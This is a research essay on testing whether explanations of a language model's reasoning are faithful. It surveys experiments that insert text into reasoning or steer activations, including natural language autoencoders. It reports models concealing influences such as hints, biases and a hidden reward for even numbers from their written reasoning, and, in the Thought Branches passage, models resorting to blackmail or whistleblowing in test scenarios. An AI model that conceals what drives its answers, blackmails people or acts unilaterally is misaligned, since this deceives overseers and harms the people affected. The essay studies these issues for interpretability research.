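In an invented example, a model works out the cost of painting a wall in 100 steps. It finds the area of the wall in steps 1 to 40 and the price of paint per square metre in steps 41 to 70, multiplies them in steps 71 to 80, and checks the result in steps 81 to 100. The explanation describes how the model finds the price and includes the price, so a = 40 and b = 70. The table compares the saving from this explanation with the savings from three texts that work in other ways. The first states the answer and ends the run at once. The second makes the model skip its checks. The third offers a shortcut that takes 25 steps to reach the answer from any point in the run.

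| Pause after step | Steps left | Account of the price | Answer given away | Checks skipped | 25-step shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 20 | 55 |
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 35 |
| 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 25 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

If the researcher paused only after step 50 and saw a saving of 20 steps, the account of the price and the skipped checks would explain the saving equally well. A further pause after step 70 can distinguish them. If the account of the price is right, the text should save nothing at that point, but if the model is skipping checks, it should still save 20 steps. This pattern is stronger evidence than one speed-up because the researcher has to predict several numbers in advance, including where the text should have no effect. A text that helps for some general reason is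 unlikely to stop helping at exactly the step where the described work ends.

The pattern of savings mainly shows at what point the model does the work. Because the explanation contains the price, a decoy that reached the same price by a different method would produce the same pattern. To test the method, the researcher must leave the result out of both texts and pause the model partway through the work, where an account of the right method fits the calculations already made. The pattern appears only when the researcher adds the text to the model's intact state. If the text replaces that state, the model will take the same time wherever it was paused.

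A model's written steps may not show when it reaches its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a probe, a small program that reads information from activations, to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models. On questions that mostly required recalling facts, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, long before another model could predict it from the written text. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and activations became more informative at about the same rate. For the recall questions, an explanation that followed the written steps would predict time savings that continue until late in the run. But if the model has its answer from the start, the time until the answer settles should not shorten at all.

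Some decisions form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model's decision at four points in its reasoning. Through the first three-quarters, the probe scored 0.64 to 0.68 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), no better than predictions from the text alone. At the end it scored 0.976. The researchers warn that by then the activations may contain information copied from the written explanation, so a match between activations and explanation at the end doesn't show that the stated reason was there from the beginning. Speedups measured at earlier pauses would not have this problem.

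Real measurements will be less tidy than the table. Copies of a run vary in length, and how much an interruption lengthens a run may depend on when it comes. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step a tenth of the way through, the reasoning grew by 35% on average, compared with 60% when they inserted it seven-tenths of the way through, although Phi-4-reasoning-plus inflates both figures. The researcher therefore needs to test the comparison texts at every pause. Copies continued from neighbouring pauses in one run also share the same beginning, so six pauses provide less evidence than six separate problems would.

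### How much a result should change a belief

The weight of a result depends on how much more often it occurs with faithful explanations than with unfaithful ones. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if faithful) / P(result if unfaithful)

To use invented figures, suppose a researcher thinks an explanation has a 50% chance of being faithful, which is odds of 1 to 1. Suppose 70% of faithful explanations speed up the model, and so do 60% of unfaithful ones, because they work as hints or cut the model's checking short. A speed-up then multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, which raises the probability that the explanation is faithful from 0.5 to only about 0.54.

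Suppose that 60% of faithful explanations beat a well-matched decoy, but only 10% of unfaithful ones do. Beating the decoy then multiplies the odds that an explanation is faithful by 6, which raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.86. Faithful explanations are slightly less likely to beat the decoy than to produce a speed-up, but beating it is much stronger evidence because unfaithful explanations rarely do.

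If an explanation fails to beat the decoy, the probability that it is faithful falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, because 40% of faithful explanations and 90% of unfaithful ones fail. This is weaker evidence than a success, since a faithful explanation can fail for any of the reasons that leave a run slower or unchanged.

The result depends on the quality of the decoy and on the starting probability that the explanation is faithful. If the decoy were poorly written and 40% of unfaithful explanations beat it, beating it would raise that probability only to 0.6. If only one in ten explanations from some tool is faithful, beating a good decoy raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, and the explanation is still more likely to be unfaithful. The speed-up and the win over the decoy come from the same copies, so the researcher can't multiply the odds once for each.

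Many unfaithful explanations could realistically produce speed-ups too. Research on whether models can introspect has faced a similar problem of rival causes. In a common test, researchers plant a concept in a model's activations and see whether the model reports it. After a year of such work, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) tested several alternative hypotheses on a wide range of models and concluded that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection.

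### Why usefulness does not establish truth

The most basic objection to the speed test is that a text may help a model finish faster without accurately describing the model's reasoning. In *Thought Manipulation*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, write short outlines of how to solve problems, without calculations or answers. They then placed each outline where the larger reasoning model QwQ-32B would normally write its own reasoning. On GSM8K school math questions, the larger model's output fell from 1,791 tokens to 1,075, and its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.0%.

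The small model wrote its outlines without seeing QwQ-32B's reasoning, so the saving cannot show that the outlines described that reasoning. Some may have matched it by coincidence, since there are only so many ways to solve a school math problem. When Liu and colleagues left the space for reasoning blank, output still fell to 1,552 tokens, so about a third of the saving required no outline. An outline could also be of little use on hard problems, since the same method cut output by only 4% on a set of competition questions.

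A faithful explanation isn't always useful either, because describing work the model has already finished saves the model almost no time. Usefulness is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for faithfulness. This matters especially for natural language autoencoders, because their training rewards descriptions that are useful for rebuilding activations and, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, does not explicitly reward faithful ones.

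An explanation could speed up a run just because it is generally useful, so the speed test compares two useful texts. If each text helps more in the runs it describes, general usefulness cannot explain the difference. Shared wording still could, because the model may continue more easily from symbols and phrases that the run already uses. Both texts therefore need to use the run's own notation, and the researcher should try several wordings of each.

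### Parallel routes and missing causes

A model may use several routes at once, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that models also recall facts through several routes, and that a researcher usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

The test can miss a faithful explanation when the model uses parallel routes. Suppose one route takes 20 steps, another takes 30, and either is enough to produce the answer. The answer arrives after 20 steps, so a true explanation that cut the longer route to 22 steps would not make the answer arrive sooner. If the model needs both routes, the answer arrives after 30 steps, and speeding up the shorter route makes no difference. A decoy explanation might also happen to describe a route the model was using, so that a faithful explanation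 could not outperform it. If both routes run inside a single pass through the layers, as in Claude's addition, counting tokens cannot detect any difference between them.

Zhao and colleagues address a similar difficulty in written reasoning. Removing a step that the model uses may leave the answer unchanged because earlier steps already support it. They therefore repeat the measurement with the earlier steps damaged, to see whether the step then makes a difference. In the speed test, the researcher could likewise damage the work on one route and time the explanation of the other. This is practical for written work, but the researcher has to find a route inside the activations before damaging it, and may then know enough to judge the explanation without timing anything. Without such a check, a positive result supports the claim that the model used the described route, but not the claim that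 it used no other.

Another problem is that everything in a partial explanation may be true while the decisive cause is missing. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes models that were asked in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They sometimes answered yes both times, with a coherent argument for each. Rates reached 13% in some production models but were much lower in reasoning models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. Preliminary evidence suggests that the models were biased towards one answer. An explanation drawn from such an argument might well speed the model up, and might include only facts the model had considered, but it would omit the bias.

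If an explanation that replaces the model's state preserves only half of the work done, it leaves out something useful. But a general tendency to say yes is part of the model's parameters and remains when the researcher deletes the state, so an explanation could preserve all the work without mentioning that tendency. Asking the question in reverse exposes the bias directly, so the speed test cannot replace tests that change the question.

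### Instructions and altered runs

Models are trained to follow instructions in text, and may treat an explanation as one. *ConciseHint* (2025) shortened reasoning by repeatedly inserting a demand for a concise answer. Liu and colleagues found that asking QwQ-32B to conclude quickly without showing its steps cut its output on GSM8K to 665 tokens, compared with 1,075 with an outline. The instruction contained nothing about the problem. One prompt in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) supplies hints for solving the problem and also asks the model to use fewer tokens if it uses the hints. Any saving could come from the hints or from the request.

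An obedient model would also follow the decoy, so comparing the explanation's effect with the decoy's removes any general effect of obedience. An explanation that describes the model's next steps needs another check, because the model may take those steps because it was told it would. If a researcher tells a model that it is about to try 4 and 15, it will probably try them, whatever it would have done otherwise. The researcher can check this against the undisturbed copies. If most of them also went on to try that pair, the explanation correctly predicted what the model would do anyway, but if few did, the text changed what the model did.

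A last objection is that the steered run may use a different process from the original, in which case we can't use its speed to learn about the original. The paraphrasing experiment shows that this can happen, since models that read a less doubtful version of their own reasoning expressed less doubt for the rest of the run. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines the faithfulness of an attribution, which assigns credit for a result to parts of the model's input, and accepts only interventions of a kind the model encountered in training. A paragraph about "the model" inserted into the model's own reasoning would probably fail this standard. An explanation in the first person and in the model's usual style would come closer to meeting it.

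Researchers can also check how similar the two runs are. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a model that answers directly with the same model answering after written reasoning, and measures whether both rely on the same internal features. The overlap was greatest in the later layers, typically more than 70% of the way through the model. A speed test could compare the original and steered runs in this way, but overlap in late layers alone would be weak evidence, because both runs end on the same answer and some of the shared features may represent it. Shared intermediate results, such as the same factor pairs in the same order, would be more convincing.

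The objection is weaker when the explanation covers only work done before the pause, because steering could not have changed that work. The researcher uses the resumed copies only to find out which description fits the resulting state. When the explanation covers later work, the researcher has to infer what the original run would have done from copies that were given text the original did not have.

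## Experiments that insert text into a model's written reasoning

Researchers have inserted corrections, requests to hurry, stock phrases and hints into models' reasoning, mostly to reduce the computation models need or to make them more robust. None of these experiments tested whether an explanation was true, but they show how readily models use inserted text and how much it can change the length of their reasoning for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

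### Corrections that models distrust

The procedure closest to the speed test comes from Wu and colleagues, who interrupted Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2 as they worked on problems ranging from school math to programming tasks and AIME, a hard American math competition. To test whether a model could use new information partway through, Wu and colleagues altered details in 1,401 problems. The model started on the altered version, and an inserted update then restored the original. One triangle problem began with two sides of 10 units and asked for the smallest possible perimeter. The update changed the sides to 8 units and asked for the largest possible perimeter. A model that did not use the update would usually get the answer wrong.

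The researchers first inserted the update with only a pair of tags around it. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late, even though the researchers had told the models at the start to expect updates. In many of the failures, the model expressed doubt that the update was right and continued with the original problem. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt, and attribute about 80% of the errors to it when the update came 30% of the way through. Self-doubt was more common in math than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed very little of it.

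They then added a few sentences in the model's voice stating that it had received an update, had verified that the update came from the user, and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss of accuracy on the two easier math sets and reduced it on AIME and programming. The added sentences were in the first person and also confirmed the source of the update, so either feature could have helped. When the researchers instead ended the reasoning and sent the update as a new message from the user, accuracy was only slightly lower than with the added sentences. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making clear who sent the update.

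A model should be less likely to reject an explanation than an update, because an explanation doesn't contradict the problem the model has been working on. But if the model ignores a faithful explanation because it reads like foreign text, the explanation will save no time. A researcher could reduce this risk by writing the explanation, the decoy and the false explanation in the model's voice. Telling the model that all three are reliable would be a mistake, because it might then follow the false explanation as readily as the faithful one.

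Using an update took extra reasoning, but usually less than starting again. On programming tasks, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of its original amount of reasoning. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B kept their accuracy on the easier math sets after an update, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which Vitenko steered, lost up to 75% of its accuracy. A very small model may be unable to combine new text with half-finished work, in which case even a faithful explanation would fail the speed test.

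### Requests to hurry and stock phrases

In another part of the study, Wu and colleagues inserted a first-person note that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible. Qwen and GPT-OSS then wrote less, while Magistral barely changed. Accuracy stayed about the same on the easier problems. But on AIME and programming problems, Qwen and GPT-OSS sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once, which the researchers call panic, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.

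In one example, GPT-OSS had to find the chance that a lottery prize winner had won the grand prize. It had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and only one wins the grand prize, so the chance is 1/115. After the request to hurry, it reached the last step sooner but got it wrong. It wrote that it had everything it needed, ended its reasoning and answered 1/105.

The request contained no information about the problem, so it could reduce the number of tokens only by changing how the model worked. An explanation could do the same by implying that the work is nearly complete. If the model then abruptly stops reasoning but happens to give the reference result, the speed test will record a large reduction in tokens. The researcher should therefore check how many copies stop reasoning within a few tokens of the inserted explanation, and whether as many do so after the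 decoy.

When the request came 90% of the way through the reasoning, the models sometimes spent more tokens responding to it than they would have needed to finish. An explanation inserted that late could slow the model down even if it were accurate, because responding to it could take more work than it saves.

Short phrases can also shorten reasoning considerably. In *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) steered models by starting some reasoning steps with phrases such as "Okay, moving on" and "Putting it together". When the model is uncertain how to begin its next step, their method generates several versions of the step, including one without an inserted phrase, and keeps the version with the best score. The score is higher for text to which the model assigns high probability, and for text where the model's predictions change a lot between its early and final layers,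 which the researchers take as a sign of deeper reasoning.

The researchers tested four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of math and science questions. Responses shrank to between 40.5% and 50.4% of their usual length, and average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. On GSM8K school math questions, Qwen3-4B's responses shrank from 2,156 tokens to 596, and its accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.2%. The choice of phrase affected accuracy. When the method could also insert a phrase that led to a conclusion, Qwen3-8B's responses shrank to a third of their usual length, but its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 58.1% to 46.5%.

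These phrases don't describe a way to solve the problem, yet they shortened the reasoning more than most explanations could. A single inserted paragraph would probably save less, since the method intervenes repeatedly and chooses between several continuations. If the explanation included "putting it together" and the decoy didn't, that phrase alone could account for the whole difference in speed between them. If a researcher generates several continuations and keeps one, the time to result must also include the time spent generating the discarded ones.

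### Answering sooner or only stopping sooner

To distinguish reaching an answer sooner from stopping sooner, Carlon and colleagues compared runs on the same question after the same number of tokens. They used the answer from any run that had finished by then and made the model choose an answer immediately in the others. They gave their instructions before the reasoning began, rather than pausing it to insert text, but the same comparison would work for a speed test.

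One instruction gave Qwen3-14B a token limit and asked it to be concise. Its typical reasoning became 12% to 17% shorter on 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader set. The model stopped sooner, but at equal numbers of tokens its accuracy with and without the instruction differed by at most 2 points, and neither was consistently higher. Raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median length on the science questions only from 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

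Another instruction, which asked for concise reasoning and an early usable answer, raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 3.8 points when the researchers stopped the runs at 512 tokens. The table divides the correct answers at that point into those from finished runs and those from runs the researchers cut off. The second row is the total minus the first.

| Share of all runs at 512 tokens | Ordinary run | Early-answer instruction |
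|---|---|---|
| Finished with the correct answer | 18.2% | 31.9% |
| Unfinished, but correct when made to answer | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| Total correct | 59.7% | 63.5% |

The share of runs that had finished correctly rose by almost 14 points, but the total rose by less than 4. Many ordinary runs could already have given the right answer at 512 tokens but were still writing. The instruction mostly made runs end sooner.

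The instruction seems to have improved the unfinished reasoning as well. In 2,476 of the 4,000 pairs of runs, neither run had finished by 512 tokens, and accuracy in these pairs was 2.7 points higher with the instruction (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0). Like any comparison limited to unfinished runs, this one overrepresents harder questions. By 2,048 tokens, only 644 such pairs remained, and the interval for the difference was −4.8 to +5.5 points.

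Carlon and colleagues found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. They let a low- or medium-effort run finish and cut off a high-effort run at the same length. The finished run was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of the advantage of lower effort came from cases where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. When neither had finished, the differences were smaller, and high effort was sometimes more accurate.

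A speed test that measured only when the run ended would count all of this as faster reasoning, so the test also needs forced answers. The researcher must also confirm that forced answers can reveal an earlier answer. Carlon and colleagues tested this with scripted reasoning that gave the answer early, and accuracy at 64 tokens rose from 25% to 100%.

### Getting a model to use the text

Models can ignore inserted text even when it is correct and they need it. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, saw this while preparing training data. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking attempt 2,500 competition math problems. When an attempt failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a reference solution, cut the reasoning back to its last useful step and added a hint. In early runs, Qwen often ended its reasoning as soon as it resumed. Other times it started the next paragraph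 with a word such as "Wait", dismissed the hint and returned to its own approach.

In response, the researchers rewrote each hint in the model's style and opened it with a statement that the reasoning was unfinished, usually followed by questions for the model to work on. For the 200 tokens after the hint, they also blocked the model from ending its reasoning or using words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They obtained accepted solutions to 2,130 problems, 1,362 of them with at least one hint. On the remaining 370 problems, the model ignored or contradicted every hint until it ran out of attempts, even though the most detailed hints carried out the step it was stuck on.

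A speed test could reuse the rewriting, but blocking words would distort the timing. A model that can't end its reasoning for the first 200 tokens can't finish sooner, and blocking "Wait" may shorten its reasoning regardless of what the text describes. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote their hints at five levels, from naming the next goal, through giving a method, to carrying out a single step. These levels could help match explanations to decoys. If both texts are at the same level, a difference in their effect on speed is less likely to come from one giving away more of the solution.

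The effect of an inserted sentence also depends on where it came from. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues studied scenarios in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. These sentences were written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context, and they had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. The researchers also had the model continue from the same point many times and selected sentences in which it expressed the intended idea by itself. These sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that models override outside text because it seems irrelevant or not their own.

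A language model has no record of who wrote the words in its context, so it would continue the same way whether it or a researcher had written a given sentence. The advantage of the model's own sentences must therefore come from how their wording and content fit the preceding text.

A researcher could collect explanations by resuming the model many times and keeping the continuations in which it describes its own method. But a model that is factoring a quadratic will rarely write that it is completing the square, so the decoy description would usually have to come from elsewhere. The explanation might then speed the model up more than the decoy does because it sounds more natural at that point in the text. Testing both descriptions on both kinds of run helps only partly, since each would sound natural in its own kind of run. The researcher would also need to rewrite both descriptions in the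 same style, different from the model's own, and check whether the explanation still speeds the model up more.

Experiments by von Recum and colleagues show how strongly unfamiliar text can affect the length of a model's reasoning. They chose 600 math problems that all nine of their models could solve, altered the written reasoning in seven ways at five points, and continued each altered chain eight times, producing about 1.5 million continuations for math alone. Whatever the alteration, most models still reached the correct answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. This is encouraging for a speed test, which needs copies that reach the same result at different speeds.

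These results give another reason to doubt that irrelevant text is a good control. Inserting a random Wikipedia paragraph lengthened every model's reasoning by at least 53%. QwQ-32B wrote 167% more after a Wikipedia paragraph, but only 6% more after random characters and 8% more after a correct step from another model.

Of these texts, Von Recum and colleagues' paraphrases are the closest to an accurate account of the model's own work, and replacing the original reasoning with them resembles the replace version of the speed test. Three of the models then wrote about 60% less further reasoning than they did with the original text, and Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote more than three times as much, although the amount should have stayed about the same if only content mattered. An accurate explanation could therefore score far too high or too low on retained progress simply because the model responds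 to the explanation's style.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

A hint can affect a model's reasoning without appearing in it. In a small informal experiment, a researcher gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B a multiple-choice question about anatomy, with a small square next to the correct option. The model chose the same answer as it had without the square, but its reasoning used about 40% fewer tokens. The reasoning contained fewer phrases such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and never mentioned the square. The model also gave the correct letter a much higher probability of coming next, starting early in its reasoning.

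If the square caused the saving, neither the answer nor the written reasoning revealed it, because the answer was the same both times and the reasoning read like ordinary recall of anatomy. The length was the clearest sign that the two runs differed. This supports measuring time, since a test that checks only for a changed answer would have found nothing. But the length doesn't identify the cause, and the researcher knew about the square only from having put it there.

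The experiment is too small to establish that the square shortened the reasoning. The 40% figure compares responses to a single question, and lengths vary by chance. For each of the ten sentences in the ordinary reasoning, the researcher also removed that sentence and everything after it, then let the model continue ten times. The answer stayed the same, but the new reasoning was almost always shorter than the original. This suggests the original run was longer than usual, so part of the 40% may be due to chance. A proper test would need many questions and many runs of each, with squares beside wrong options as well as right ones.

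A speed test could miss even a real effect of this kind, just as it could miss a bias towards answering yes. Every copy would still have the square in its question, so the anatomical argument from the hinted run might save time as an explanation even though it doesn't mention the square.

Macar and colleagues found a way to separate a hint from the reasoning it produced. They used the same DeepSeek model and questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, adding a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They ran each question 100 times with the note and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the note made that wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each of these questions, they picked a chain of thought that ended with the professor's answer but never mentioned the professor.

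They then copied the opening of this reasoning into a prompt without the note, first one sentence, then two, and so on, and let the model finish 100 times from each point. The more of the hinted reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the professor's answer. The rate usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence causing the increase. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In their full set of runs, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

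Some of this rise was inevitable because the researchers chose chains of thought that ended on the professor's answer, and the last sentences of such a chain will favour that answer whether or not a hint produced them. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would make a useful comparison. The gradual rise is still informative, because a model that had copied the professor's answer and invented a justification might have produced reasoning that a model without the hint would reject.

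Transplanting resembles the replace version of the speed test, except that it keeps the written work and removes one of its causes. Macar and colleagues counted answers, but a researcher could also time the copies. If an influence builds up over many sentences, an explanation of it should have no sharp point at which it stops being useful, so the predicted speedup would be harder to distinguish from that of a generally helpful text. Removing the hint at the pause also doesn't undo its influence, which remains in the sentences already written.

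Models may not report such influences even when the text is in their own reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment on DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models, using questions on which each model normally named a particular expected item in over 99% of its answers. With hints injected into their reasoning, the Qwen models named it less than 15% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was affected less and still named the item in about 26% of cases after an extreme hint and 44% after a plausible one. As the title indicates, the models don't acknowledge the influence. A researcher running a speed test should therefore measure whether a model used the explanation rather than rely on asking it.

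### Deference to a professor, a friend or a dog

Models may follow a suggestion even if its source has no credibility. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence that attributed an answer to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. They tested Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B on 800 questions each and suggested one option per question, regardless of whether it was correct. Qwen and Gemma answered every question 500 times with each hint and 500 times without one, and SmolLM3 answered 200 times in each case.

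The researchers measured the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the answer's probability. The professor had the most influence, while the friend and the dog had nearly equal influence. For Qwen and Gemma, the dog's suggestion raised the log-odds by an average of at least 2. A rise of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which would raise a probability of 25% to about 71%.

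Guo and colleagues also told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was. Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

3r / (1 − r)

A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so the factor is 1 and the suggestion should have no effect. Below 25%, the suggestion should count against the answer it names. But both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 0%. As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the factor should grow about 360-fold, but it grew about 4.3-fold for Qwen and 1.5-fold for Gemma.

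Warning the models about the suggestion only partly reduced its influence. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the log-odds of the suggested answer still rose by about 0.44, enough to raise an answer's probability from 25% to about 34%. The models did move away from an option when the professor ruled it out, so they could use a direct denial much better than information about reliability.

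If an explanation in a speed test implies an answer, a note that the explanation may be wrong is therefore unlikely to cancel that answer's effect. Deference also varied by question, and where the friend's suggestion had a large effect, the dog's usually did too (correlations between 0.78 and 0.89). This is another reason to compare the explanation and the decoy on the same problem.

Guo and colleagues placed the hints in the question and measured changes in answers, not in the length of reasoning. Their models were also small, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether deference makes a paused model faster. A researcher could test this by attributing the reference result to a dog and timing the copies that are given it. If they finish as quickly as copies given the explanation, deference alone could account for the explanation's speedup.

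## Experiments that steer a model's internal activations

A model can disregard an inserted sentence because the sentence doesn't resemble the model's own writing. Researchers can avoid this by changing the model's activations instead, which adds no text. But they first have to convert the explanation into numbers, which can lose or alter its meaning.

### Turning words into a change of activations

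The simplest method is to add a direction, which is a list of numbers that stands for one concept. The researcher collects texts that express the concept and texts that don't, averages the model's activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, built directions for 334 concepts this way, each from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without it. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations during a run:

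h → h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the direction and α is the strength. For the quadratic, a researcher could find v by subtracting the average activation over runs that complete the square from the average over runs that factor. This direction might capture the choice of method, but probably not a detail such as which factor pairs have already failed.

Researchers can also give the explanation as text to a second copy of the model, record its activations, and copy these into the paused run. This carries over more detail, but also anything else the second copy was processing. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, limited this problem by transferring only selected directions. They showed Claude a history of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy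 or sad. Claude repeated A when happy and switched to B when sad. When the researchers exchanged the "repeat" and "switch" directions between the two runs, both choices flipped.

A third method is to train another model to convert text into an activation. Such a model could in principle convert a whole paragraph, including how its parts relate. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders contain such a model.

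### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. Its two halves are a verbaliser, which writes the text, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activations it rebuilds. The researchers insert the activation at the position of a placeholder in the verbaliser's fixed prompt, and the verbaliser then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.

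An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write notes on what a language model would need to track to predict the next words. They trained the verbaliser to produce each note from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

The main stage of training has no notes to imitate. The verbaliser learns from the reward for a close match, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its error. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's language from drifting far from where it started.

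The researchers measure quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The notes alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main stage raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Scores grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes several times as much training.

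These autoencoders were trained mostly on ordinary text, so they may do worse in the middle of a solution, as Vitenko's did. They also describe a state rather than the process that a faithful explanation has to describe. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a related tool that would describe what happens between an earlier layer and a later one.

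### Steering with an edited description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their descriptions had anything to do with what the model wrote next. They returned to the couplet about the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the verbaliser's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. They subtracted the original from the edited version to get a difference Δ, and added it to the model's activation at that one token:

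h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The symbol ‖h‖ means the length of h, so α is the size of the change relative to the activation. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme when the researchers replaced the whole activation with the rebuilt one instead of adding a difference. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they used an autoencoder trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning. An explanation may therefore be right even if steering with it has no effect, because the researcher may have steered at the wrong layer.

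The result supports only the original description's claim about the rhyme. That description also contained invented details, including a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt. Both versions included the heading, so the subtraction would have cancelled most of its effect.

A direction made from the word "mouse" might also make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, and added the resulting direction at the last token of the line of code. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random direction, and it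 still always answered with a number. The edit only replaced "reward" with "penalty", so it could not have worked by promoting a word that appeared in the answer. However, the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

Both experiments measured which answer the model gave, not how quickly, but the same subtraction could help in a speed test. A researcher could write two descriptions of the paused state that differ only in whether the model is factoring or completing the square, and turn the difference into a direction. Adding this direction should speed up copies that were factoring and slow down copies that were completing the square, and subtracting it should do the opposite. Both descriptions would have the assured tone that can cut a model's checking short, so the effect of that tone would mostly cancel out.

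### What a good reconstruction leaves open

Training does not reward descriptions for being true, so the two halves could develop a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets a phrase differently from a human reader. In some early runs without the notes, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction scores rose.

To look for a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and gave the altered versions to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, whereas they should have fallen sharply if they depended on a particular wording or order. The drop also did not grow during training. Making the descriptions more coherent or shortening them to two or three sentences lowered the scores much more, but those changes also removed content, so the larger drop is not clear evidence of a code.

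Even without a code, the descriptions contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than claims that appeared once. The reconstructor probably needs little more than the theme, since passages about different Korean chronicles are likely to produce similar activations.

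Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though reconstruction improved a great deal. All these checks concern claims about the text the model was reading. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check and could be wrong more often.

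The verbaliser is also a capable language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it could infer more than the activation contains. If the activation holds two numbers that the model is about to multiply, the verbaliser could multiply them and include the product in its description. In a speed test, this description would save the model time by giving it a result it had not yet reached.

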